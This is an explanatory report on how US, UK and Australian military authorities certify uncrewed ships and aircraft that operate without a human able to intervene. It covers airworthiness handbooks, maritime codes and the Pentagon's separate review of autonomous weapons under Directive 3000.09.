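# Certifying Military Systems That Operate Without a Human in the Loop

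## What certification means and why it assumes a person in charge

Military certification is a formal decision by an authorised official that a ship, aircraft or vehicle may operate within stated limits. Armed services have long-established procedures for certifying machines with a crew aboard or an operator at the controls. Those procedures fit badly when nobody is aboard and nobody can step in remotely. The official then has to approve a system that will make a captain's or pilot's decisions by itself, such as which way to turn to avoid an approaching ship or where to land a helicopter. Much of the American work on this problem comes from Donald Costello, a US Navy officer who wrote his doctorate on it, and Huan Xu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland. Costello and Xu reported in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (2023) that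 the US Navy had no approved process for certifying an autonomous vessel to do the work of a qualified commanding officer and crew.

The certifying official is the person or office that weighs the evidence and signs the certificate or clearance. Certification evidence is the data and analysis that justify the signature. For a ship, much of it comes from measurement. The contract may require the vessel to reach 32 knots and hold that speed for five minutes in a given sea state, and a trial shows whether it can. Naval aviation engineers call each piece of evidence an "artifact", which can range from one expert's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis. Artifacts can't eliminate risk, so the official uses them to judge how much remains and then accepts it. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes such officials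 as averse to risk and doubts that computer simulation alone will ever persuade them.

### Who decides, and who can step in

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that controls a machine. A system has a human in the loop when a person must act for it to work, as when an operator steers a boat by radio. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene or guide it. Usage varies a little. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, took their terms from the standards body ASTM International, whose aircraft glossary describes the human on the loop as someone who can guide a system that has authority to act without oversight. In practice the data link matters more than the wording, because a drone whose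 operator can override it has a human on the loop only while the link holds.

Automation and autonomy differ in how much the machine decides. Automation carries out predefined responses, such as "maintain altitude" or "fly the published approach". Autonomy is the ability to choose a course of action in situations nobody planned for. A modern airliner can fly from take-off to touchdown without any control input from the pilot, but this is still automation because its designers set the responses beforehand.

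Engineers also separate deterministic from non-deterministic behaviour. A deterministic system produces one known output for a given set of inputs. If a system is non-deterministic, nobody can predict its exact behaviour from the inputs. Costello and Adams treat automated functions as deterministic and autonomous ones as typically non-deterministic. "Non-deterministic" has a looser meaning here than in computer science. A neural network with fixed weights may well return the same answer to the same image every time, but engineers who cannot predict its output for a new image have much the same trouble certifying it as they would a system whose output varies.

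Two naval drones show what a service can do without autonomy in this sense. Neither had to make any judgments when it lost its link to its controllers and nobody could intervene. The X-47 was an experimental jet that in July 2013 made the first landing of a large fixed-wing drone on an aircraft carrier. Members of its flight test team told Costello they had kept it deterministic to simplify certification. They hard-coded every emergency procedure. If the aircraft lost its link, it would either fly a preplanned approach to one of three airports or ditch in the ocean. The Navy and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil regulator, gave it limited certification on those terms. Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* describes a similar arrangement for the MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. Its operator programs the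 route before the flight and is responsible for the aircraft throughout. If the Fire Scout loses its link, it flies to a preplanned point and lands there without checking whether the spot is suitable.

Merchant shipping has its own scale, with four degrees of autonomy. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, set it out while reviewing how its conventions would apply to autonomous ships.

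| Degree | How the ship operates | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated processes and decision support, with some operations unsupervised at times | Seafarers aboard run the ship and are ready to take control |
| 2 | Remote control | An operator elsewhere is in the loop, with seafarers also aboard |
| 3 | Remote control | An operator elsewhere is in the loop, with no seafarers aboard |
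| 4 | The ship makes decisions and takes actions independently | On the loop or out of it: the definition does not settle which |

The scale is a poor guide for a certifying official because it mixes who is aboard with who decides. A Degree 3 ship has an empty bridge but still has a human in the loop. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, advised shipowners insured with West P&I to answer "not applicable" when a form asks for a conventional ship's degree of autonomy. The IMO created the degrees for its review and gave them no mandatory status, and the wording of Degree 1, read alone, seems to fit many modern vessels. The definitions in the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) do not include the degrees. That code refers to "modes of operation", which are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons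 on board.

### How a ship and her captain qualify

A new class of US Navy ship goes through trials before anyone examines the crew. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2017), the handbook of the Navy's shipbuilding supervisors, lists dock trials and a "fast cruise", a rehearsal with the ship still moored, before the builder's trials. The contractor demonstrates what the vessel can do in the builder's trials, and the Navy then does its own evaluation in the acceptance trials. Inspectors also check the hardware and software against the government's specifications. The standards at this stage are typically objective.

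Before a deployment, afloat training groups, the Navy units that assess crews, then work with other evaluators to check whether the captain and crew can operate the ship's systems while carrying out their assigned duties. This assessment also has set standards, but Costello and Xu note that the result ultimately depends on Navy leaders' subjective decisions about the crew's competence.

Qualifying as a commanding officer takes much longer. A typical commanding officer holds the rank of commander, was commissioned about 15 years earlier and has spent at least 60 months assigned to a surface ship. He or she has qualified as an engineering officer of the watch and as a tactical action officer, taken several courses, demonstrated ship-handling at sea, passed an oral board and been selected by a screening board. Some of these steps have right answers, but in many others senior officers look at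 how the candidate makes decisions under stress. Costello and Xu trace the process to two centuries of naval tradition. Its purpose is to let the Navy's leaders trust one person's judgment where that person may be unable to reach a superior.

Navy regulations make the captain's responsibility absolute, so a captain may delegate authority but never responsibility. Because captains have to sleep, they appoint officers of the deck to act for them on the bridge. Before each appointment, senior officers watch the candidate at work and the captain chairs an oral board. The captain also leaves these officers standing orders, the first of which is to alert the captain if there is a question of what to do. An autonomous vessel with no human in or on the loop cannot follow that order because it has no one to alert.

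### Clearing the aircraft, trusting the pilot

Naval aviation divides the machine from the person even more sharply, because different organisations handle them. Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) clear the aircraft. Specialists in fields such as flight controls, software and system safety review the artifacts in their own areas, and certification officials combine the reviews into a flight clearance. Much of the evidence comes from test flying. Developmental test establishes whether a system meets its written specification, for instance whether an aircraft reaches Mach 1.4 at 10,000 feet in a level acceleration. Operational test establishes whether ordinary fleet users can carry out the mission with the system under realistic conditions. In the final clearance, NAVAIR certifies that a qualified pilot can safely complete the aircraft's mission in it, which is a narrower claim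 than that the aircraft is safe.

A Navy helicopter pilot's commanding officer decides whether the pilot is qualified. The pilot joins a fleet squadron for about 36 months. To become a helicopter aircraft commander, the person responsible for the aircraft, the pilot must in that time qualify as a second pilot, complete a syllabus, log the required flight experience and face an oral board. Training to land in unprepared places, such as an open field beside a highway or a gap between city buildings, alone takes 17 events and 36 flight hours.

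A pilot who has done all of this can still fail to qualify, because the commanding officer must also have come to trust the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. Costello therefore calls the qualification a "trust process". Costello and Xu point out that any pilot can follow directions or fly a simple mission when everything goes to plan. By designating a pilot, the commanding officer vouches for how the pilot will cope when things do not go to plan.

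### What goes missing with the person

Clearing a machine for use and trusting the person in charge of it depend on each other, as the Navy's automatic carrier landing system shows. The system can land a jet on a carrier with no input from the pilot. Testers recertify the equipment on each carrier every 24 months, mainly by showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the average touchdown point of the aircraft's arresting hook lies within 15 feet of the intended spot. The Navy still relies on experienced pilots to cover what these tests do not. Except in an emergency, it allows pilots to use the automatic mode only if they have completed at least one six-month deployment aboard ship because, according to Costello, a new pilot may not know when an approach has become unsafe and so may not take over.

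Ordinary testing also assumes a person in charge, though less visibly. Testers can fly only so many conditions, and officials have accepted the untested remainder because they believe that a pilot or operator who meets a new situation will take in the information and make a proper decision. Without that person, the machine has to handle the untested conditions itself, and the official has no evidence of how it will do so. Costello and Adams found that the airworthiness criteria engineers currently use generally assume deterministic behaviour, so a machine that uses its own judgment in place of the pilot's does not fit them.

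A machine could sit the pilot's exams, but the result would mean less. An oral board tests a candidate's judgment with a handful of scenarios. The officers can extrapolate from the answers because they have seen the candidate fly and know a good deal about how people who reason well in one emergency behave in another. Nobody has comparable grounds for extrapolating from a machine's correct answers. In flight trials of a self-landing helicopter, Costello found that the system could do the task under controlled conditions but not under conditions nobody had anticipated, which are the cases for which a commanding officer wants a trusted pilot.

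A trusted human is not a perfect standard. Costello and Xu mention several fatal accidents, in the 15 years before they wrote, in which naval aviators made decisions that led to failed landings. The process by which a commanding officer comes to trust a pilot also doesn't measure how often qualified pilots decide badly, so engineers can't yet test a system against the requirement that it be "as good as a qualified pilot." Costello aims to turn at least some of what commanding officers look for into evidence that engineers can review.

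Responsibility is harder to replace. The operator of a Fire Scout is responsible for the aircraft, and the captain of a destroyer is responsible for the ship. Costello asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft did something unexpected, but he does not settle the question. He observes that somebody always ends up answering for a military system in the field, possibly the service member who employs it or the individual who certified it. Officials therefore have good reason to hesitate before certifying an autonomous system.

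Civil regulators also still require a person in charge. The preamble to the IMO code acknowledges that earlier IMO rules assumed a minimum crew aboard. The code, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now, allows autonomous or remotely operated technology to replace functions of that crew, but it requires human oversight and control. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on a late draft, identifies an apparent contradiction in requiring human oversight of a ship that is called autonomous because its systems work without human intervention. The adopted wording eases the problem somewhat, because it applies "autonomous" to particular processes and equipment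 under specified conditions, and a person can oversee a function without performing it. That person is still a human on the loop, however. The code does not apply to warships, and it offers no ready-made approval for a navy that wants to send out a vessel with nobody in that position.

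## Which military authorities certify, and what their rules leave out

Who can approve a military system for unsupervised operation, and under which rules, depends on the country, the service and whether the system is an aircraft or a vessel. Most of the rules already cover uncrewed machines, because armed forces have long operated drones and boats by remote control. They contain much less guidance on machines that make their own decisions while nobody can intervene.

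### Why armed forces sign their own certificates

Armed forces certify most of their own equipment because civil regulators have little authority over it. According to a US Navy briefing on uncrewed aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no jurisdiction over the equipment or operation of military aircraft, apart from air traffic control, and the government agency that operates an aircraft is responsible for certifying it. This applies to aircraft the armed forces own, and to aircraft they use but do not own if they fly them outside the terms of their civil certificates.

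Military authorities can also accept risks that a civil regulator could not. Costello and Adams explain that civil certification depends on compliance, so an aircraft may get no certificate if its software has not been through the required development steps. A US military authority can record the shortfall as a safety risk, which an official of suitable rank can accept. When an urgent mission leaves no time for a proper assessment, the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires the authorities to still give commanders a way to fly, using whatever practical measures will reduce the risk.

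An official could therefore clear an autonomous aircraft that does not meet the existing software criteria, but would have to justify the decision without a civil precedent and take responsibility for the risk.

Military certification partly overlaps with civil regulation. A US military authority may base its own approval on an FAA certificate, provided it addresses any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment. The overlap is larger at sea, where British and Australian civil regulators have jurisdiction over some uncrewed boats that companies build or operate for defence, so a developer may encounter the civilian rules first.

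### Who signs

US Department of Defense policy requires each military department (Army, Navy and Air Force) to have an airworthiness authority, who must be a general, an admiral or a civilian of equivalent rank. The authority issues the approval that an aircraft needs before it flies. The name of this approval varies by service, and NAVAIR's is called a flight clearance. The organisation running the process must be independent enough of the acquisition programme and of operational pressure to be objective. NAVAIR's instruction covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, from developmental testing to fleet operations, including their software and the surface-based equipment that controls drones. An aircraft that is an autonomous weapon needs a separate review under DoD Directive 3000.09.

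Approval of a US Navy ship is split between trials of the vessel and an assessment of its crew, but an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) has no crew to assess. In 2023, Costello and Xu found that no approved process filled this gap.

In the UK, the Defence Maritime Regulator registers defence vessels and audits the organisations that operate them, while the Naval Authority, a group of engineers inside the Ministry of Defence, certifies that the vessels meet safety standards. The ministry's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains how these processes apply to uncrewed surface and underwater craft. Each registered vessel must have an "accountable person" within the ministry, who shows that the vessel meets the regulations and authorises its use.

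Australia puts more of the burden on the officer responsible for the capability, called the capability manager. *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, a 2024 naval engineering paper by Horne, Grimley and colleagues at the Office of the Defence Seaworthiness Regulator, describes the system. The capability manager must have a "seaworthiness case" that covers both the vessel's ability to do its task and the risks to people and the environment. The regulator issues guidance and checks compliance.

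| Machine | Authority | Governing document | What the approval covers | Operation with no human able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | Airworthiness authority of each military department | DoD Instruction 5030.61, with criteria from MIL-HDBK-516 | An aircraft configuration, within approved limits of use | Operators must be qualified; version C of the handbook has no criteria specific to autonomy |
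| US Navy ships | Navy inspectors for the vessel; Navy leaders for the crew | Separate rules for ship trials and for crew assessment | The vessel and her crew, each assessed separately | No approved process as of 2023 |
| UK defence vessels | Defence Maritime Regulator for registration; Naval Authority for certification | Defence Maritime Regulations and Naval Authority Rules | A vessel that is safe to operate and an organisation that operates it safely | Possible with enough evidence; a crewed vessel is the benchmark |
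| Australian defence vessels | Capability manager, under the Defence Seaworthiness Regulator | Defence Seaworthiness Management System Manual | Fitness for a defined task, with risks reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Same goals as for crewed vessels; no tailored technical standard as of 2024 |

The last column contains three kinds of gap. Sometimes no rule covers a machine that decides by itself. Sometimes a rule exists but assumes that a person is involved. Sometimes the rule sets a goal that a machine might well meet, but nobody has agreed how to show that it does. A regulator can fix the first kind by writing a rule, and the second by amending the rule or granting an exemption. The third is harder, because somebody has to work out what would count as evidence before anyone can write it down.

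### Aircraft criteria with nothing on autonomy

The clearest example of a missing rule is in MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a Department of Defense handbook that the American services share. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft of every type, and lists criteria, the standards for meeting them and the methods engineers can use to show compliance. Each airworthiness authority draws on the list to set an aircraft's "certification basis", the criteria that the aircraft has to meet. The handbook is for guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement.

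Costello and Adams reviewed the handbook and the airworthiness instructions of all three services. They found criteria for software, system safety and vehicle control, but none written specifically for autonomous systems. They thought the broad criteria would still generally apply. Because the handbook is guidance, its lack of specific criteria does not forbid autonomy. In practice, each programme has to devise its own standards and then persuade the authority to accept them.

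Engineers normally assess software by breaking the system into functions and asking what would happen if each one failed. The worse the outcome, the more demanding the development and testing must be. The US military calls this the "level of rigor". Costello and Adams note that engineers take human oversight into account when they decide how critical a function is. Removing the person therefore tends to raise the level of rigor that the software needs. Machine learning makes that rigor harder to achieve, because much of the system's behaviour comes from its training data and engineers can't trace it to a written requirement.

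The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) uses "complex functions" to mean software, such as neural networks, that learns its behaviour instead of following pre-programmed steps. It warns programme offices that when such software supports a safety-critical function, it typically does not meet every verification expectation in the handbook's section on computer systems. Programme offices may therefore need a special architecture and a tailored set of standards. The advisory does not supply those standards, but it urges the offices to consult the Air Force's airworthiness engineers early.

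The consultancy Dayton Aerospace announced in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026) that a new version of the handbook had come out on 29 May 2026 after three years of work. Each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance. The method separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those they can leave until operations or operational testing. That should help a programme seeking permission for trials only. The announcement does not mention autonomy.

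A year earlier, Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) had predicted that every standard would carry a specific, measurable metric and that most requirements about the development process would be removed. This would suit autonomous functions whose performance can be measured, such as a camera locating a refuelling hose. It would be less helpful for functions that require judgment, because engineers have no agreed metric for it. Dayton Aerospace also expected existing contracts to stay on 516C and new ones to use 516D, with no mixing of the two, so the older criteria will probably remain in use for years.

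Other recent revisions have changed little on this point. The 2022 advisory applies to every version of the handbook, and Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* still listed it as current in February 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD 62-6* (2025), the service's top-level airworthiness policy, lists a new format and the creation of the Space Force as its main changes. After the Air Force reissued its detailed airworthiness instruction in June 2025, the Air Force Test Center amended its *AFTCI 62-602* by memorandum to let engineers with delegated authority release modified aircraft for flight if the modifications comply with 516C. An aircraft with a learning system in a safety-critical role would presumably struggle to qualify for that shorter route.

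The American criteria also matter outside the United States. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) records that all its criteria were revised to align with 516C, so European authorities that use them start with much the same criteria as the American services.

### Rules that presume a person

The Department of Defense's airworthiness policy acknowledges that the risk of losing the aircrew may not apply to uncrewed aircraft, but it still requires officials to identify and accept the risks to people on the ground. It also assumes that a person flies the aircraft. Every operator must either hold a pilot's rating or qualify as an operator of uncrewed aircraft, and the aircrew must receive a manual of limits and emergency procedures before flight. An official could perhaps treat whoever launches an autonomous aircraft as its operator, but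 emergency procedures are of little use to someone who has no means of carrying them out.

Australian law's definition of a defence vessel assumes a crew. Horne and colleagues explain that the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, the civil regulator, has jurisdiction over a vessel unless an exception applies. One exception covers vessels that the armed forces operate for military purposes. To qualify, a vessel must be under the command of a member of the forces, bear external marks of nationality and be "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". A boat with nobody aboard may not meet the last condition. It would then come under the civil rules, which also assume that people are aboard to operate and supervise the vessel.

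A second exception, for government vessels that serve only as naval auxiliaries, has no such wording about a crew. Legal scholars cited by Horne and colleagues argue that autonomous vessels can also meet the military definition, because command means carrying out a commander's intent and does not require a person to oversee every decision. No court has ruled on the question. The maritime authority can offer guidance but has no power to decide whether a particular boat qualifies.

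The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses much the same words, defining a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under military discipline. The definition matters because warships have special rights and protections. When Horne and colleagues wrote, no autonomous vessel on Australia's Defence Vessel Register flew the naval ensign or the national flag, either of which would generally have signalled that Australia regarded the vessel as a warship or a naval auxiliary.

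In the meantime, exemptions have kept Australia's uncrewed boats at sea. According to Horne and colleagues, every autonomous vessel that had operated under the civil law for domestic commercial vessels had relied on them. An exemption solves the immediate problem for one boat, but it gives the next developer no standard to build to, and its conditions may have little to do with the boat's risks. The rules also rest on an old assumption that a vessel will last ten years or more. Many uncrewed craft are small, change design often and have short lives, so a survey regime designed for ships can cost far more than the risk justifies.

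Horne and colleagues still argue that Australia's defence system can accommodate these vessels, because it sets goals and leaves open how to meet them. They work for the regulator, so their claim is as much about how they intend to apply the rules as about the rules themselves. They concede that the Australian rules contained no technical standards specific to autonomous vessels. A voluntary code of practice existed, and the country's new naval classification authority planned a section of its rules for remote and autonomous systems.

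Their recommendations to defence regulators cover three areas: enabling tests, trials and operations, collaborating at home and abroad, and developing the rules. They put particular weight on "learning by doing". In exercises such as the Australian navy's Autonomous Warrior, uncrewed vessels run up against the limits of the existing rules, and regulators can see what to change. This is a sensible way to find rules that assume a human crew, because the assumption becomes clear when someone tries to apply them to an uncrewed vessel. It may be less useful for learning how much evidence of a system's good judgment is enough to certify it.

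### How the UK sorts uncrewed vessels

Under the British Ministry of Defence guide, a registration committee first classes each craft as a "vessel" or "equipment" based on its physical characteristics and intended use. The regulator, the Naval Authority and experts from the project attend. A vessel must follow the collision rules (COLREGs) and the other main maritime conventions or, where that is impossible, meet their intent by other means. Operators of equipment must still keep other people at sea safe, which may mean following the collision rules near other shipping. The registrar can leave low-risk equipment off the register.

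A vessel then receives a high, medium or low risk category. The category depends on the vessel's length, speed, displacement and payload, the integrity of its software, the novelty of its design, the waters and traffic it will meet, and the degree of human control. A chart in the guide shows the required assurance rising as the vessel operates further from its controllers or with less communication. High- and medium-risk vessels need Naval Authority certificates covering their key hazards. The category can change during a vessel's life, so a vessel that moves from trials to operations may need more evidence.

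The assurance model has two halves, "safe to operate" and "operated safely". On a conventional ship, "safe to operate" is mostly about the hull and machinery, and "operated safely" is mostly about the people. This division is less clear on an autonomous vessel because software does some of the crew's work. According to the guide, regulators understand autopilots fairly well, but a vessel that decides on and carries out its own manoeuvres does "not fit within the existing regulatory framework".

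Some of the guide's answers are provisional. The guide explains that a boat that cannot take anyone aboard does not breach the duty to help people in distress, which applies only to ships in a position to help. Its remote controllers must still alert the authorities once they learn of the emergency, and might hold the boat in place as a communications relay. For a vessel with no remote controller, the guide advises the ministry to keep the technology under review until the IMO gives directions. The ministry was also waiting for legal advice on whether an unresponsive craft counts as a vessel or as equipment for salvage purposes. The guide dates from August 2024, before the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships took effect.

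### A civilian code as the way to sea

Many British uncrewed boats first go to sea under a civilian code. Companies often build and test a boat before the navy accepts it, and until then it may count as a commercial vessel. For remotely operated commercial boats under 24 metres, the main code is the third edition of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's Workboat Code. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that checks vessels against technical rules for a fee, was the first body the agency accepted to certify such boats. By April 2026 it had certified three to the code and was working on more than a dozen other systems, according to its *Trust in autonomy* (2026).

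The code gives a developer a known set of requirements and a legal way to begin trials, but it was not designed for military work. Lloyd's Register warns that it can constrain boats meant for defence while they still count as commercial. It notes that such boats may have to exceed 50 knots, alternate between the surface and underwater, or carry troops without a crew. Lloyd's Register has a commercial interest in tailored certification, but the mismatch is real enough, because meeting the civilian code shows that a boat is an acceptable workboat and leaves most of its military task unexamined.

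The Workboat Code also limits how autonomous a boat can be. Bain, who leads the Naval Authority's ships division, explains in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy* (2025) that a boat with this code as its safety baseline can go no higher than Degree 3 on the IMO scale, which means remote control with nobody aboard. For Degree 4, in which the boat makes its own decisions, the Naval Authority would expect it to meet the Naval Boat Code, an international code that sets safety goals but leaves the technical solution open. Autonomy is then treated as a "special function" on top of that baseline and needs its own evidence.

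A developer who starts with the civilian code can therefore get to sea quickly but then face a second round of argument. Some of the earlier work can be reused. Bain reports that owners have added autonomous features to already certified boats by revising the risk assessment for the new use. A vessel under test in open waters does not automatically have the Ministry of Defence's legal protections, even if the ministry is the intended customer. Whether the ministry or the civil agency is in charge usually depends on who owns and controls the boat, whether a Crown servant is accountable for it and whether it is providing a service to defence. Bain advises developers to approach the civil agency unless they will be using a military range and the ministry's own risk controls.

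### As good as a crewed vessel

Where an uncrewed vessel cannot comply directly with a rule written for crewed ships, the UK applies a "principle of equivalence". The accountable person must identify the rule's purpose and show that the vessel meets it at least as well as a conventional crewed vessel would. A machine can therefore satisfy a rule that presumes a human lookout if it does the lookout's job. The vessel must also behave safely and predictably across its whole intended range of operations and in any reasonably foreseeable emergency, but the principle does not specify how to demonstrate this.

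Safety engineers have few established methods to draw on. In *Unmanned and autonomous maritime*, a 2020 conference paper, Howard, Chilcott and Parkin point out that conventional safety engineering deals mainly with what happens when something fails. An autonomous vessel can be dangerous even when every component works, for instance if it misreads another ship's movements. Howard and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company that supplies ship control systems, looked to the car industry's standards. One addressed hazards that arise without a failure, but it covered only cars with an alert driver ready to take over. Another suited more independent vehicles and set out what a safety case for them must contain. They concluded that the maritime sector first needed a single framework for describing autonomy, on which it could then build assurance methods.

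The Naval Authority already certifies vessels without one. By June 2025 it had certified more than 50 boats at Degree 3. Bain describes three routes to a certificate at Degree 4 but doesn't say how many vessels hold one, so it is unclear how much these routes have been used.

Under one route, the vessel may operate autonomously if nobody else is within three nautical miles, or if it has shown that it can keep to set limits on how closely and how soon it will pass other traffic. If either condition fails, an operator ashore or someone aboard must be able to take direct control. This is a human on the loop, even though the certificate is for Degree 4.

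Another route to certification allows other traffic but requires proof that the vessel can detect uncharted objects at an adequate range, work out how close they will come, or do both. An adequate range is at least the distance at which a human could detect them from the vessel's steering position, if it had one. Testers also examine how the system keeps the commanding officer and the coxswain (who would otherwise steer) informed. The acceptable passing distance depends on the weather, traffic, speeds and nearby hazards.

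Vessels gain the widest freedom through simulation. An independent organisation that the Naval Authority recognises tests the vessel's navigation system in a synthetic environment and assesses how it applies the collision rules. Its report serves as evidence for the certificate, which may still restrict the vessel to certain places or situations. Bain does not claim that a simulation report is sufficient by itself, but the approach differs from the United States, where Costello doubted that simulation alone would ever persuade naval aviation officials.

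These routes weaken the view that no path to certification exists, but they keep people more involved than the label "Degree 4" suggests. Bain states that, by default, any vessel presenting a hazard to other mariners must follow the collision rules and have a competent coxswain watching over it. The routes also make most progress on the parts of seamanship that are easiest to measure. A tester can compare the ranges at which a camera and a lookout spot a buoy, but Bain gives no comparable figure for how often a competent crew misjudges a crossing. On that point, the benchmark is as hard to test against as the standard "as good as a qualified pilot".

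## The separate review for autonomous weapons

A US military vessel or aircraft that can select and attack targets by itself may need approval from senior Pentagon officials as well as a certificate. The rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive covers the use of force. The authorities that certify the machine still judge whether the vessel can avoid a fishing boat or the aircraft can land safely.

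### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the department calls "operator-supervised", and weapons with a human out of the loop. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

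A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot. The operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group", which the 2023 revision defines as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla. A general class of ship does not qualify. An armed boat sent against three vessels that the operator picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a boat that may attack any missile boat it meets is autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this definition the revision's most significant clarification.

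The category is broad enough to include both a missile battery whose crew watches every shot and a boat that hunts alone for weeks. Michael Horowitz was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the revision came out. In October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. The directive's exemptions make some of these distinctions.

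### Two common misreadings

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. A commander might therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target before launch, and then have no means of intervening.

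An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more input from an operator. A weapon with no link to its operator can only break off. Scharre takes the rule to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it is also a misreading to think it covers every autonomous military machine. An unarmed ship that crosses an ocean making all its own navigational decisions is outside the directive, even if it is heavy enough to sink another vessel in a collision. The directive's testing requirements therefore do not apply to that ship and do not fill the gap that Costello and Xu found in the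 Navy's procedures.

### Taking one vessel through the flow chart

The revised directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon can avoid the review if an earlier approval already covers it, or if it fits one of four exemptions:

- It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode.
- It is operator-supervised and defends crewed platforms or installations against sudden or overwhelming attacks, engaging only "materiel", which means equipment and not people.
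- It is operator-supervised and defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels that are deployed on operations, again engaging only materiel.
- It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

A hypothetical patrol vessel sails with nobody aboard and makes its own navigational decisions. The flow chart does not apply to it while it is unarmed. Once the navy fits a weapon, whether the vessel needs the separate review depends on what the weapon does and who can stop it.

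| Version of the vessel | Deciding point | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Unarmed platforms are outside the directive | No |
| Armed, with an operator selecting every target | The weapon is semi-autonomous | No |
| The weapon selects attacking drones by itself, and an operator can stop it | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| The same weapon, with no operator able to stop it | The weapon is not operator-supervised | Yes |
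| The weapon seeks out enemy ships across the patrol area | The task is attack and not defence | Yes |
| The weapon selects people as targets | The exemptions for supervised weapons cover materiel only | Yes |

The third row shows that a navy can put a weapon that selects its own targets on an uncrewed vessel without any senior review. Scharre notes that the 2012 version required senior approval for this. The new exemption is also looser than the one for crewed ships, because it is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending", because in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. He also pointed out that an enemy tank is materiel but usually has people inside, which is also true of most boats.

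The difference between the third and fourth rows depends on the data link. The 2023 revision also allows the supervisor of a weapon that defends a crewed base to be somewhere else. Breaking Defense took this to mean that the weapon may still fire if the network fails, but the directive's definitions suggest a stricter reading. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. On that reading, a vessel that could go on selecting targets after losing its link would not be operator-supervised and would need the review. The point matters a great deal for a vessel that the navy expects to be out of contact, but the directive does not settle it explicitly.

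An exemption removes only the senior review. The programme must still meet the directive's testing requirements and complete a legal review. Acquisition rules must also require the programme to record why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's approvals are additional to those under other policies, so the armed vessel still needs whatever certificate it needed when it was unarmed.

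### Who approves, and when

A weapon that needs the review must pass it twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

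At the first review, officials must verify that the weapon's design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for the risk to non-targets and minimises failures. They also check that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the programme must have demonstrated that operators can use the weapon with appropriate care, that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The legal review must be complete, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause it to fail.

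An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving the patrol vessel from open ocean to a crowded strait could well require new reviews.

Experiments can go ahead without either approval. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in a major programme, at an equivalent milestone. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests and exercises. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense counted the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships among the projects still at the science and technology stage.

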